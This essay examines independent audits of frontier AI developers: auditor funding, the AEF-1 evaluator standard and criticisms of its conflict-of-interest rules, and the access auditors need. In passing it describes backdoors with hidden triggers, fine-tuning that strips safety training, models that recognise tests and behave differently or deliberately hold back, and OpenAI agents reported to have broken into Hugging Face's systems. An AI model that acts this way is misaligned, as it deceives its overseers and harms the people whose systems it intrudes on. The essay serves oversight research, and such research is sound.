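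METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed around $71 million in six months, for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. Barnes had earlier said that METR was open to donations from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. AVERI accepts money from current and former employees below executive level, whom Brundage described to Kahn as people who "know where the bodies are buried". AVERI does not conduct audits itself.

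Relying on donors has its own problems, since a single funder can become hard to replace. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists a grant of $22.7 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026 (*Support us*). Donors' beliefs can also affect how people receive an auditor's findings. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has financed much of the work on catastrophic AI risks. These ties may help explain why evaluators have studied some risks more than others. Developers can easily cite them to dismiss an unwelcome report, although the ties do not make its measurements wrong.

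Koivula and Tlaie propose that the largest developers pay into a common fund instead. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and select and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. Large American companies pay similar amounts for financial audits. Assessors would move to a different developer after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

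Germany has a precedent: more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a boiler inspection association there after a brewery explosion in 1865. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices. Such a fund prevents any one developer from dismissing its assessor. It does less to counter interests that all developers share, such as keeping audits narrow, particularly if their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, convenes the founding members, as the two authors suggest.

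Public funding avoids commercial pressure on auditors, and governments have begun to provide it. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to assist the European AI Office. NTIA favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red teaming, and the European think tank interface has called for grants, competitions and stronger government evaluation bodies in the EU. But an evaluator with a public grant still needs the developer's permission to see internal material unless the law requires access, and a new government can end the grant.

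The clearinghouse comes closest to the Gujarat design. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit, so developers would pay for audits without choosing who does them. The Federation of American Scientists argues that Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it prefers accredited private auditors under government oversight to an agency that does the testing itself. However, political influence could also reach the clearinghouse, since it would decide who may audit and who gets the work.

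Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a related proposal that relies more on the market. The government would set safety standards, licensed organisations would compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and developers could opt in to gain a trusted mark and legal clarity. Competition could improve the tests or make verifiers more lenient, depending on who picks the verifier and how readily the government withdraws licences. Developers have acknowledged this risk; according to Fathom, Anthropic's policy framework supports licensing and pooled funding, with safeguards to stop developers from shopping around for evaluators.

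Both the clearinghouse and the licensed market rely on developers to join voluntarily, whereas Gujarat's plants could not refuse to take part. A developer confident in its safety work would have good reason to join, but one with something to hide could stay out or leave after a bad result. Buyers and insurers could discourage this by refusing to deal with companies outside the scheme. They would need to check what the scheme covers, because even a neutrally chosen auditor with a narrow assignment could give a developer a respectable certificate without examining its most serious risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the public.

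## What should an auditor disclose about itself and its terms?

Every way of paying auditors puts some pressure on their judgement, so readers need to know which pressures applied to each audit. Suppose an auditor of hiring software had worked for its vendor until a month before the audit. The audit could still be accurate, but a reader who knew about the job would check the reasoning more closely and might want a second opinion. That reader would also want to know who chose the auditor, what the vendor refused to show the auditor, and whether the vendor removed anything from the report.

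AEF-1 is a standard for disclosures of this kind. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published it on 4 December 2025 as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists the standard among the projects its staff contributed to. Evaluators are well suited to write such a standard because they know from experience how a developer can obstruct an assessment, but they also had an interest in setting conditions that they could already meet.

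### What the standard forbids and what it only requires evaluators to disclose

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist, which METR completed for a risk report it published in May 2026. SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether AI models could help people cause biological harm, co-developed the standard and has published an account of how it meets five of its main conditions:

- The evaluator obtains enough access and resources for the work, and tells readers if it did not.
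- It keeps conflicts of interest to a minimum and discloses those that remain.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the written conclusions.
- It describes its methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them.
- It protects sensitive information, and tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

The rules on conflicts of interest include both a prohibition and disclosure requirements. Under requirement 2.2, an evaluator must be able to state that "the system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The system provider is the developer of the system under review. If that developer owned most of the evaluator, the evaluator could not truthfully make the statement, and disclosing the ownership would not satisfy the requirement.

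Under Requirement 2.3, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Under Requirement 2.4, they must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The checklist divides this second duty into specific questions, including whether there are equity stakes, such as any that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator that answers yes has met the duty to disclose and may still be able to continue the evaluation.

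A developer may also pay for an evaluation. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, discloses in every public report whether it received funding, and never accepts money that depends on the results. The last rule rules out a bonus for a favourable finding, but it does not remove the incentive to please a developer in the hope of repeat business.

The AI Evaluator Forum has since proposed stricter terms for evaluators who work inside developers. In its open letter of September 2026, it proposes that frontier AI companies be barred from owning or governing these evaluators and from doing other significant business with them. The signatories cite AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and say far more work is needed.

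### How Transluce and SecureBio apply it

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, allows it to accept money from developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations, but each year Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from these sources. In 2025, employees of Anthropic supplied 32% of its revenue and employees of OpenAI another 6%, all as donations that the donors could not restrict to a particular project. The companies themselves supplied none, and by November 2026 Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations.

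More than a third of Transluce's revenue in 2025 came from people at two leading developers, a source of money that METR refuses. Some readers will trust Transluce less for this, and they can make that judgement only because Transluce published the figures.

The figures also depend on a narrow definition, because Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. A 2025 donation from someone who left Anthropic in 2024 with a large shareholding would not count towards the 32%, and neither would one from an outside investor in the company. The percentages also don't show how many people gave, which matters because an evaluator would risk much less funding by upsetting one of fifty small donors than by upsetting a single large one.

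Transluce's rules for its staff go beyond disclosure. Transluce bars anyone from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. For other conflicts, Transluce may take the person off the evaluation or give their work extra scrutiny. These rules also apply to board members and to contractors supervised by its employees. Transluce itself holds no equity in developers.

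SecureBio's principles deal more with the terms of each assessment. Before a model's release, SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will use. It also requests a version without safety filters or safety training, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Its reports list the versions it received and how long it had them. SecureBio also tells readers if it thinks its access was too limited to assess some ability or safeguard.

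Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds biological details that could help an attacker. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, which makes it harder for the developer to quote a reassuring result out of context. It publishes corrections if it finds errors or changes its opinion.

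SecureBio withholds some information from developers. It keeps a private set of test tasks and checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it has shared. A large gap would suggest that a model had learned the shared tasks in training. SecureBio also reports only overall scores, so that developers cannot work out which tasks to train their models on. Publishing every question and answer would make an evaluator more transparent but its next assessment less reliable.

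Both organisations enforce these policies themselves, and neither policy provides for an outside body to check compliance. An evaluator that left an awkward tie off its checklist would break the standard, but readers could not easily find out.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman made the best-developed criticism of AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (28 November 2026), which argued that many of the Forum's members have close ties to the industry they evaluate. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of the evaluation organisation Guidelight previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity in the effective altruism movement. Bak-Coleman asked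 how people would react to the same ties if the companies were BP and Shell.

The post uses METR's own policy to criticize the evaluators. METR has its staff write down the details of any potential conflict of interest and consider whether, if METR published them all, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less. This is a good test, but METR has to judge how that person would react, whereas publishing the details would let readers judge for themselves.

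People involved in AEF-1 responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to the standard, which prompted a second post on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). As of 5 December, no formal reply from the Forum or its members was known.

One complaint in the second post is that AEF-1 is far longer than the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which is about a page long. That comparison is a little unfair, since AEF-1 also covers access, methods and redaction. A more serious complaint is that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI and about a third are self-citations. The Forum could have borrowed some rules from medicine, which has dealt with industry influence for decades.

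#### Past jobs and pending offers

The employment question on the checklist covers only current jobs, so an evaluator who left the developer last week can truthfully answer no. So can one who has just finished a consulting contract with the developer or is negotiating a job there.

Bak-Coleman gives an example of each. A former OpenAI researcher worked on METR's May 2026 risk report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. Another researcher had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the safety document for its GPT-4o model, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. During METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks about a job there, but METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment.

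The journal PNAS considers competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. A similar rule would have covered the former OpenAI employee, who wrote about the move to METR in September 2025, eight months before the report. Such a rule would require people to disclose their ties without necessarily barring them from audits. This matters because many of the people who understand a developer's systems learned about them by working there. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay that appeared before Bak-Coleman's posts, had already objected to criticism of such moves between developers and auditors.

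Requirement 2.4 partly answers the criticism. Its general duty to disclose potential conflicts could reasonably cover a recent job or a pending offer, even without a specific question about either. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, which suggests METR told readers about them anyway. But a general duty lets the evaluator decide what counts as a conflict. A direct question about the past four years and any current negotiations would leave much less room for a convenient judgement. Disclosure may also be too weak for a pending offer, because the person has an immediate reason to please the developer. An evaluator could take that person off the work until the talks end.

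#### Relatives

AEF-1 singles out direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. He then evaluates the company while his sister offers him a well-paid job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

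The ICMJE's recommendations count personal relationships and rivalries, as well as financial ties, as possible conflicts of interest. AEF-1's general duty could cover the sister too, but again only if the evaluator chose to mention her. Requiring evaluators to list every friend and former colleague would be unworkable in a field this small, but it would be reasonable to expect them to name close relatives who work for the developer or own a significant part of it.

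#### Donors' holdings

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with $100 million in a developer's shares could lose far more from a damaging report than the donor ever gave to the evaluator. Even if the donor never interferes, the evaluator may know about the shares and worry about losing the next grant. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and answers that the problem is how these ties are structured, not what any individual does or intends.

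Medical rules provide only partial support. The ICMJE expects authors to name their funders and describe the funders' role in the work, but not to list each funder's investments. Bak-Coleman cites a closer comparison from the tobacco industry. In 2017, the World Health Organization refused to work with a research foundation because the tobacco company Philip Morris International funded it. That money came from the company itself, whereas many donors to AI evaluators are individuals who also worry about AI risks. Their worries could bias an evaluator towards alarm, just as their shares in developers could bias it towards reassurance. An evaluator could ask each major donor to declare any large stake in a developer, then publish the answers, without needing the donor's full accounts.

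#### Future access

An evaluator that hopes a developer will invite it back has a conflict of interest, and this is the kind that disclosure does least to address. There is no contract or shareholding to report, and almost every evaluator of unreleased models has the same hope.

Medicine has no exact equivalent, because the experts who write clinical guidelines can read published trials without a manufacturer's permission. The nearest rule is the ICMJE's advice that authors avoid sponsor agreements that restrict their access to data or freedom to publish. The Forum's letter goes further in calling for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Evaluators could also publish a list of past engagements, with the date and reason each one ended. This would at least let readers see when a developer dropped an evaluator soon after a critical report.

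### Anthropic's investment in Goodfire

Bak-Coleman's remaining criticism concerns competitors, and Goodfire illustrates it. Goodfire is a start-up that develops ways to interpret what happens inside AI models. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, invested in it in April 2025 as part of a $50 million funding round. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of the assessors that would work inside the company.

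Requirement 2.2 prohibits control only by the developer under review, here OpenAI, so it would not prevent Goodfire from assessing OpenAI even if Anthropic had control over Goodfire. It is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any such control. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment.

| Anthropic's position in Goodfire | Goodfire assesses OpenAI | Goodfire assesses Anthropic |
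|---|---|---|
| A small stake without control | Goodfire discloses the stake | Goodfire discloses the stake |
| Control | Goodfire discloses the stake | AEF-1 forbids the arrangement |

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines for treating heart disease, have stricter rules about competitors. They count an expert's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with a product in the guideline. An expert with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. Under a similar rule, Goodfire might be able to run tests and present evidence, while an assessor without such a tie reached the conclusion about OpenAI's risks.

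It is hard to predict which way Anthropic's investment would bias Goodfire. Anthropic might gain if customers thought OpenAI's models were unsafe, but Goodfire would also want OpenAI to keep it as an assessor. These two pressures need not cancel out. To judge them, a reader would need to know how large Anthropic's stake is, whether it comes with a board seat or access to Goodfire's internal information, and how much business Goodfire does with each company.

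The Forum's letter would close part of the gap, because its ban on ownership and governance applies to all frontier AI companies, including competitors of the one being assessed. The letter doesn't define how large a stake counts as ownership. Banning every small investment would exclude many commercial evaluators, so disclosing minor holdings seems enough. But AEF-1 should forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, since the competitor could influence the findings or learn its rival's secrets.

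### What an auditor should publish

Disclosures about money and staff don't show what the auditor examined or how. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 25 earlier works about AI evaluation, proposes a template covering the auditor's identity, the audit's scope and methods, the access to resources, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks it covers and in what contexts the results apply. For instance, a test of whether a model can help novices with laboratory work may reveal little about how much it would help an expert.

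METR disclosed a good deal about the terms of its assessment, published in November 2026, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. SecureBio gives developers less power to redact, and the Forum's letter would limit redaction to protecting critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

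METR kept the right to disclose whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Readers can therefore learn roughly how much of the argument is missing, but they cannot check that part.

The table below lists what an auditor should publish and applies that list to this assessment. The staffing, interview and payment details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). "Critics" refers to Bak-Coleman's proposals and examples, and "not established" marks a detail that METR may have disclosed elsewhere.

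| What to publish | Origin | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership: who controls the auditor, and any stake that a developer or its competitor holds | AEF-1 | METR is a nonprofit and has no shareholders |
| Funders: money from developers | AEF-1 | METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Funders: donors' own stakes in AI companies | Critics | Not established |
| Staff ties: current jobs with the developer or its competitors | AEF-1 | None, according to METR's answer on the checklist |
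| Staff ties: recent jobs, job talks and close relatives | Critics | One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job; other ties not established |
| Selection: who chose the auditor, and its prospects of future access | Critics | METR worked by agreement with Anthropic, which controls future access |
| Payment for this work, including free services | AEF-1 | No payment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis |
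| Scope: the question and the period covered | *Audit Cards* | How far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, as of October 2026 |
| Access received, and any shortfall | AEF-1 | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use |
| Access requested and refused | Suggested by AEF-1's rule on shortfalls | Not established |
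| Methods | AEF-1 | Analysis of internal data and about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff |
| Redactions, and whether they affect the conclusions | AEF-1 | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative; METR could still share its main conclusions about risk |
| Limits of the findings | AEF-1 and *Audit Cards* | Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported high uncertainty |

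## How much access does an auditor need?

To interpret a list of the access an auditor received, readers need to know what each kind of access makes possible. Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether a chatbot could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. Through the public interface, the auditor can send requests and read the answers, as any customer can. If the chatbot refuses, the auditor learns how the product responds to ordinary users, but not whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer.

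### From the public interface to internal documents

Testing a version with fewer safeguards can show which explanation is right. Developers can provide a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the filters that screen requests and answers. They can also provide pre-release checkpoints. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside evaluators of GPT-5 secure access to early checkpoints.

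If the helpful-only model answers poorly, the auditor still can't tell from the answer alone whether the model did its best. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can show whether a model tried and failed or deliberately held back.

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples, can show whether someone could restore an ability that the developer had suppressed. A thief with a copy of the model might try this, and so might a customer if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models.

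An auditor with access to a model's weights and internal computations can look for dangers that no ordinary test would trigger. For example, a model could have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave differently. An auditor who sees only the model's answers would have to guess the trigger, but one who sees the internal computations can calculate how small changes to a request would affect the model and use the results to search systematically for harmful inputs.

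The weights do not show where the model's knowledge came from or what the model has done since its release. An auditor with access to the training data can check whether it contains virology protocols that the developer's filters missed, or the auditor's own test questions. Logs can show how the model has responded to real users. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats logs, hidden instructions and records of an agent's actions as a separate kind of access, because a company that uses another developer's model typically has these records but not the weights.

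Internal documents and staff interviews can show who knew about a worrying test result before the release, and whether they followed the company's safety policy. An auditor needs both, because what people do under a deadline may differ from the written policy.

Access does not always come in this order. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

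Writers often describe an auditor's access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they disagree about what "grey-box" means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" for logs and other records of deployment. Charnock's group classes visible reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. An audit report is therefore clearer if it lists what the auditor could do.

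### The argument against black-box audits

In early 2024, the known outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that such access was not enough for a rigorous audit, and much of the later debate starts from their paper.

The main argument for deeper access is that a language model accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs, so an auditor can test only a sample. As in red teaming, finding nothing harmful is therefore only weak evidence of safety. The auditor's choice of inputs also affects the result. A developer that knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. If the auditor sees only the output of the whole system, a dangerous model behind a good filter looks the same as a safe model.

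The paper uses sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to illustrate the advantage of white-box access. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot gives conservatives and liberals different answers. A black-box auditor can compare many conversations and report whether the answers differ. A white-box auditor can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal computations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, which is stronger evidence than finding no difference in the answers. It is still not proof, because a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are imperfect and that nobody has yet thoroughly analysed a large model.

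Apollo Research made a similar case for white-box tests, arguing that auditors can give stronger assurances if they understand why a model behaves well instead of only observing that it does. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo, which evaluates models and would benefit from deeper access. Industry also had an interest in the outcome. When Google lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as checking inputs against outputs.

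One of the paper's examples partly weakens its case. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the internals of an openly available model, then tried them on the closed models. Auditors can therefore gain some of the benefits of white-box access without the developer's permission. However, they cannot rely on this method, because an attack that fails on the closed model shows little about that model's safety.

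*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. This access lets auditors query an AI system repeatedly, works on any type of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice is too strong for today's frontier models, which may recognise a test and behave differently. The claim also assumes that the developer passes on the model's real answers.

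### Can data and computing power replace access?

Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from deeper access compared with more data or more computing power. Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose something to measure, such as a model's bias.
2. Choose a score for how well an auditor measures it.
3. Design a probe, a small neural network that does the auditor's job and learns from examples with known answers.
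4. Decide which resources to vary.
5. Train and score a probe at every combination of those resources.
6. Repeat with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw lines connecting the combinations that score equally well.

If little access with plenty of data gives the same score as deep access with little data, an auditor can trade one for the other. If extra access never improves the score, the auditor doesn't need it for that task. The best score is a lower bound on what is possible, since someone could invent a better probe.

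The researchers applied this method to three tasks, varying the number of queries or examples, the size of the probe, and how much of the model the probe could access. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind that answer, then the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of its internal calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.

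**Measuring bias.** The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For the hiring software that shortlisted 30% of women and 40% of men, it is 0.10. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and used probes to estimate each gap with between 4 and 100 queries. For medium and large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them.

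The second task was to catch a dishonest developer who sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. For example, a hiring vendor might receive one applicant's CV and send back the verdict on a similar applicant. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, probes scored about 0.5, whatever their size or amount of data. Access to the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the first hidden layer added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69.

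The third task was detecting lies told by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights each. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. Access to one hidden layer improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with 3,000 examples but no hidden layers scored 0.90, while probes with one hidden layer and 100 examples scored 0.92. Probes with one hidden layer and 3,000 examples scored 0.98. On average, more examples did not fully make up for having no access to hidden layers, although they did for one of the four models, Mistral.

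The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model under pressure gave a different answer from its usual one, probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More data often lowered these scores slightly, and deeper access sometimes did too, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the original lies. An auditor with full access could therefore be confident in a lie detector that fails on the lies the auditor needs to catch.

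The study shows that the value of access varies greatly from one task to another, but it does not settle how much access a frontier audit needs. The models in the first two tasks had only five inputs each. "Computing power" meant the size of the probe, so the results are little evidence of whether an auditor could make up for limited access by running thousands of long tests. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance, unlike a real auditor.

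### Grading access for tests of dangerous capabilities

Charnock and colleagues grade the access that evaluators receive when they test whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack. They separate three things that developers can provide: access to the model, information about it, and time. They then define three levels:

- **AL1** gives evaluators black-box access, including helpful-only versions, checkpoints, visible reasoning and the ability to turn filters off. The developer lists the dangerous topics in the training data and describes its safeguards. This level might suit a minor update.
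- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each word of the output, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. It might suit a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.
- **AL3** adds full access to internal computations, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports. It might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

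Evaluators get at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and more under AL3. The levels are meant to match three meanings of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, though Charnock's group acknowledges that the Code is open to interpretation. Actual access fell well short of these levels in 2025, when outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In January 2026, the group considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers, but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

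Charnock and colleagues claim that better access would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Evaluators miss dangers when they lack the tools to bring out a hidden ability or the time to design a suitable test. They raise false alarms when they misread a result, for instance by mistaking a memorised answer for real skill. Information about the training data and time to repeat the test would help them notice the mistake.

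The argument about missed dangers has better support, because in studies of open models, white-box methods found problems that ordinary questioning had missed. The paper gives no measurement of how much access reduces false alarms. Goyal's results on unfamiliar lies also suggest that deeper access can make a detector less accurate, at least when the auditor trains it on too narrow a set of examples.

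An auditor's resources seem to be only partly interchangeable. Charnock and colleagues say that model access, information and time do not appear to be substitutes, because a backdoor is very hard to find through questioning alone, even with the full training data. They add that evaluators with little time could partly make up for it by using output probabilities, which give precise results from fewer samples. Goyal's experiments also suggest that more of one resource can make a measurement more precise but cannot reveal something that leaves no trace in what the auditor sees.

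### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor needs access to more than a model to judge a whole company, so the AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues also cover the company's staff, records and computing hardware. The confidence each level supports depends largely on what the auditor still has to accept without checking.

| Level | Access | Duration | What the auditor takes on trust | Resulting confidence |
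|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, visible reasoning, output probabilities, and some internal information about one system | A few weeks to a few months | Most of the company's statements, including that its documents match its practice | The auditor found no glaring problems in that system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs and training data, safety documents, and interviews across the company | Months at least | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor would probably notice negligence or selective reporting in the areas examined |
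| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The conclusions are very likely true, and most concealment would come to light |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, short-notice inspections, and several independent audit teams | Continuous | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied encryption | The conclusions hold even if the company tries hard to cheat |

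For example, after three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's test results were reproducible and that the company had followed its release procedure. Neither auditor could rule out that the company was hiding a more dangerous model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. The largest developers spend billions on AI, so money is not the main obstacle to the higher levels.

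AAL-4 is not yet practicable, mainly because the technology is not ready. The auditor would have to detect even fairly small secret training runs, which requires a reliable record of what all the company's chips have run. The company could falsify ordinary records, so auditors would need hardware that produces proof of what it has run, and would have to destroy some samples to check for tampering. Governments would probably also have to be involved. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They suggest that countries could eventually use AAL-4 to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, which would not trust each other's assurances.

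The levels are a proposal, and nobody has measured how often audits at each level catch real problems. They also combine several kinds of access that an auditor may not need together. An auditor checking whether managers followed a release procedure, for example, needs documents and interviews but not the model's weights.

### Why developers limit access

Developers' most obvious concern is trade secrets. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that competition has made companies more restrictive about their data and model designs. Even modest access can reveal a lot about a model. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator that works for several developers could also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another.

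Privacy law may restrict who can see training data and users' conversations, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some technical information. Security is a more serious concern for frontier models. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and a helpful-only version could assist a malicious evaluator directly. Audits also take up the time of employees who understand the systems, and they can delay a release.

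*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the tension between protecting proprietary systems and giving evaluators enough access to assess them. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal protections could reduce the risk of leaks from evaluators to roughly what developers already accept from their own employees. They add that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly hire researchers from one another.

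These concerns are a better reason to limit how auditors handle sensitive material than to withhold it. The case for secrecy is strongest for complete copies of the weights and details that would help an attacker, and much weaker for a record of who approved a release, which a company could show an auditor with little risk to security. Casper and colleagues also point out a less respectable motive for secrecy, since deeper access could expose poor performance or careless risk management and leave the developer open to lawsuits.

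### Should access match the question?

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify the combination of access, data and computing power that each type of audit requires. Developers could then avoid handing over unnecessary sensitive material, and auditors could concentrate on getting what they need.

An experiment with medical software supports the idea. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made three flawed copies of each. A flawed copy might underestimate the risk for a group of patients or treat a known danger as protective. GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times. It had access only to their predictions and was not told that some contained planted flaws.

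Using only the models' predictions, the AI auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A purpose-written script with the same access found all 24 flaws, though its writers knew what kinds of flaws to look for. Also giving the AI auditor the weights of two of the original models barely improved its description of how those models worked. The auditor's main weakness was false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model.

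Black-box access worked well here because the models had only 25 inputs and the auditor could query them freely. The result does not apply to frontier models, which accept far more varied inputs and can produce long chains of actions. But it suggests that a regulator has little reason to demand the weights of every small medical or hiring model.

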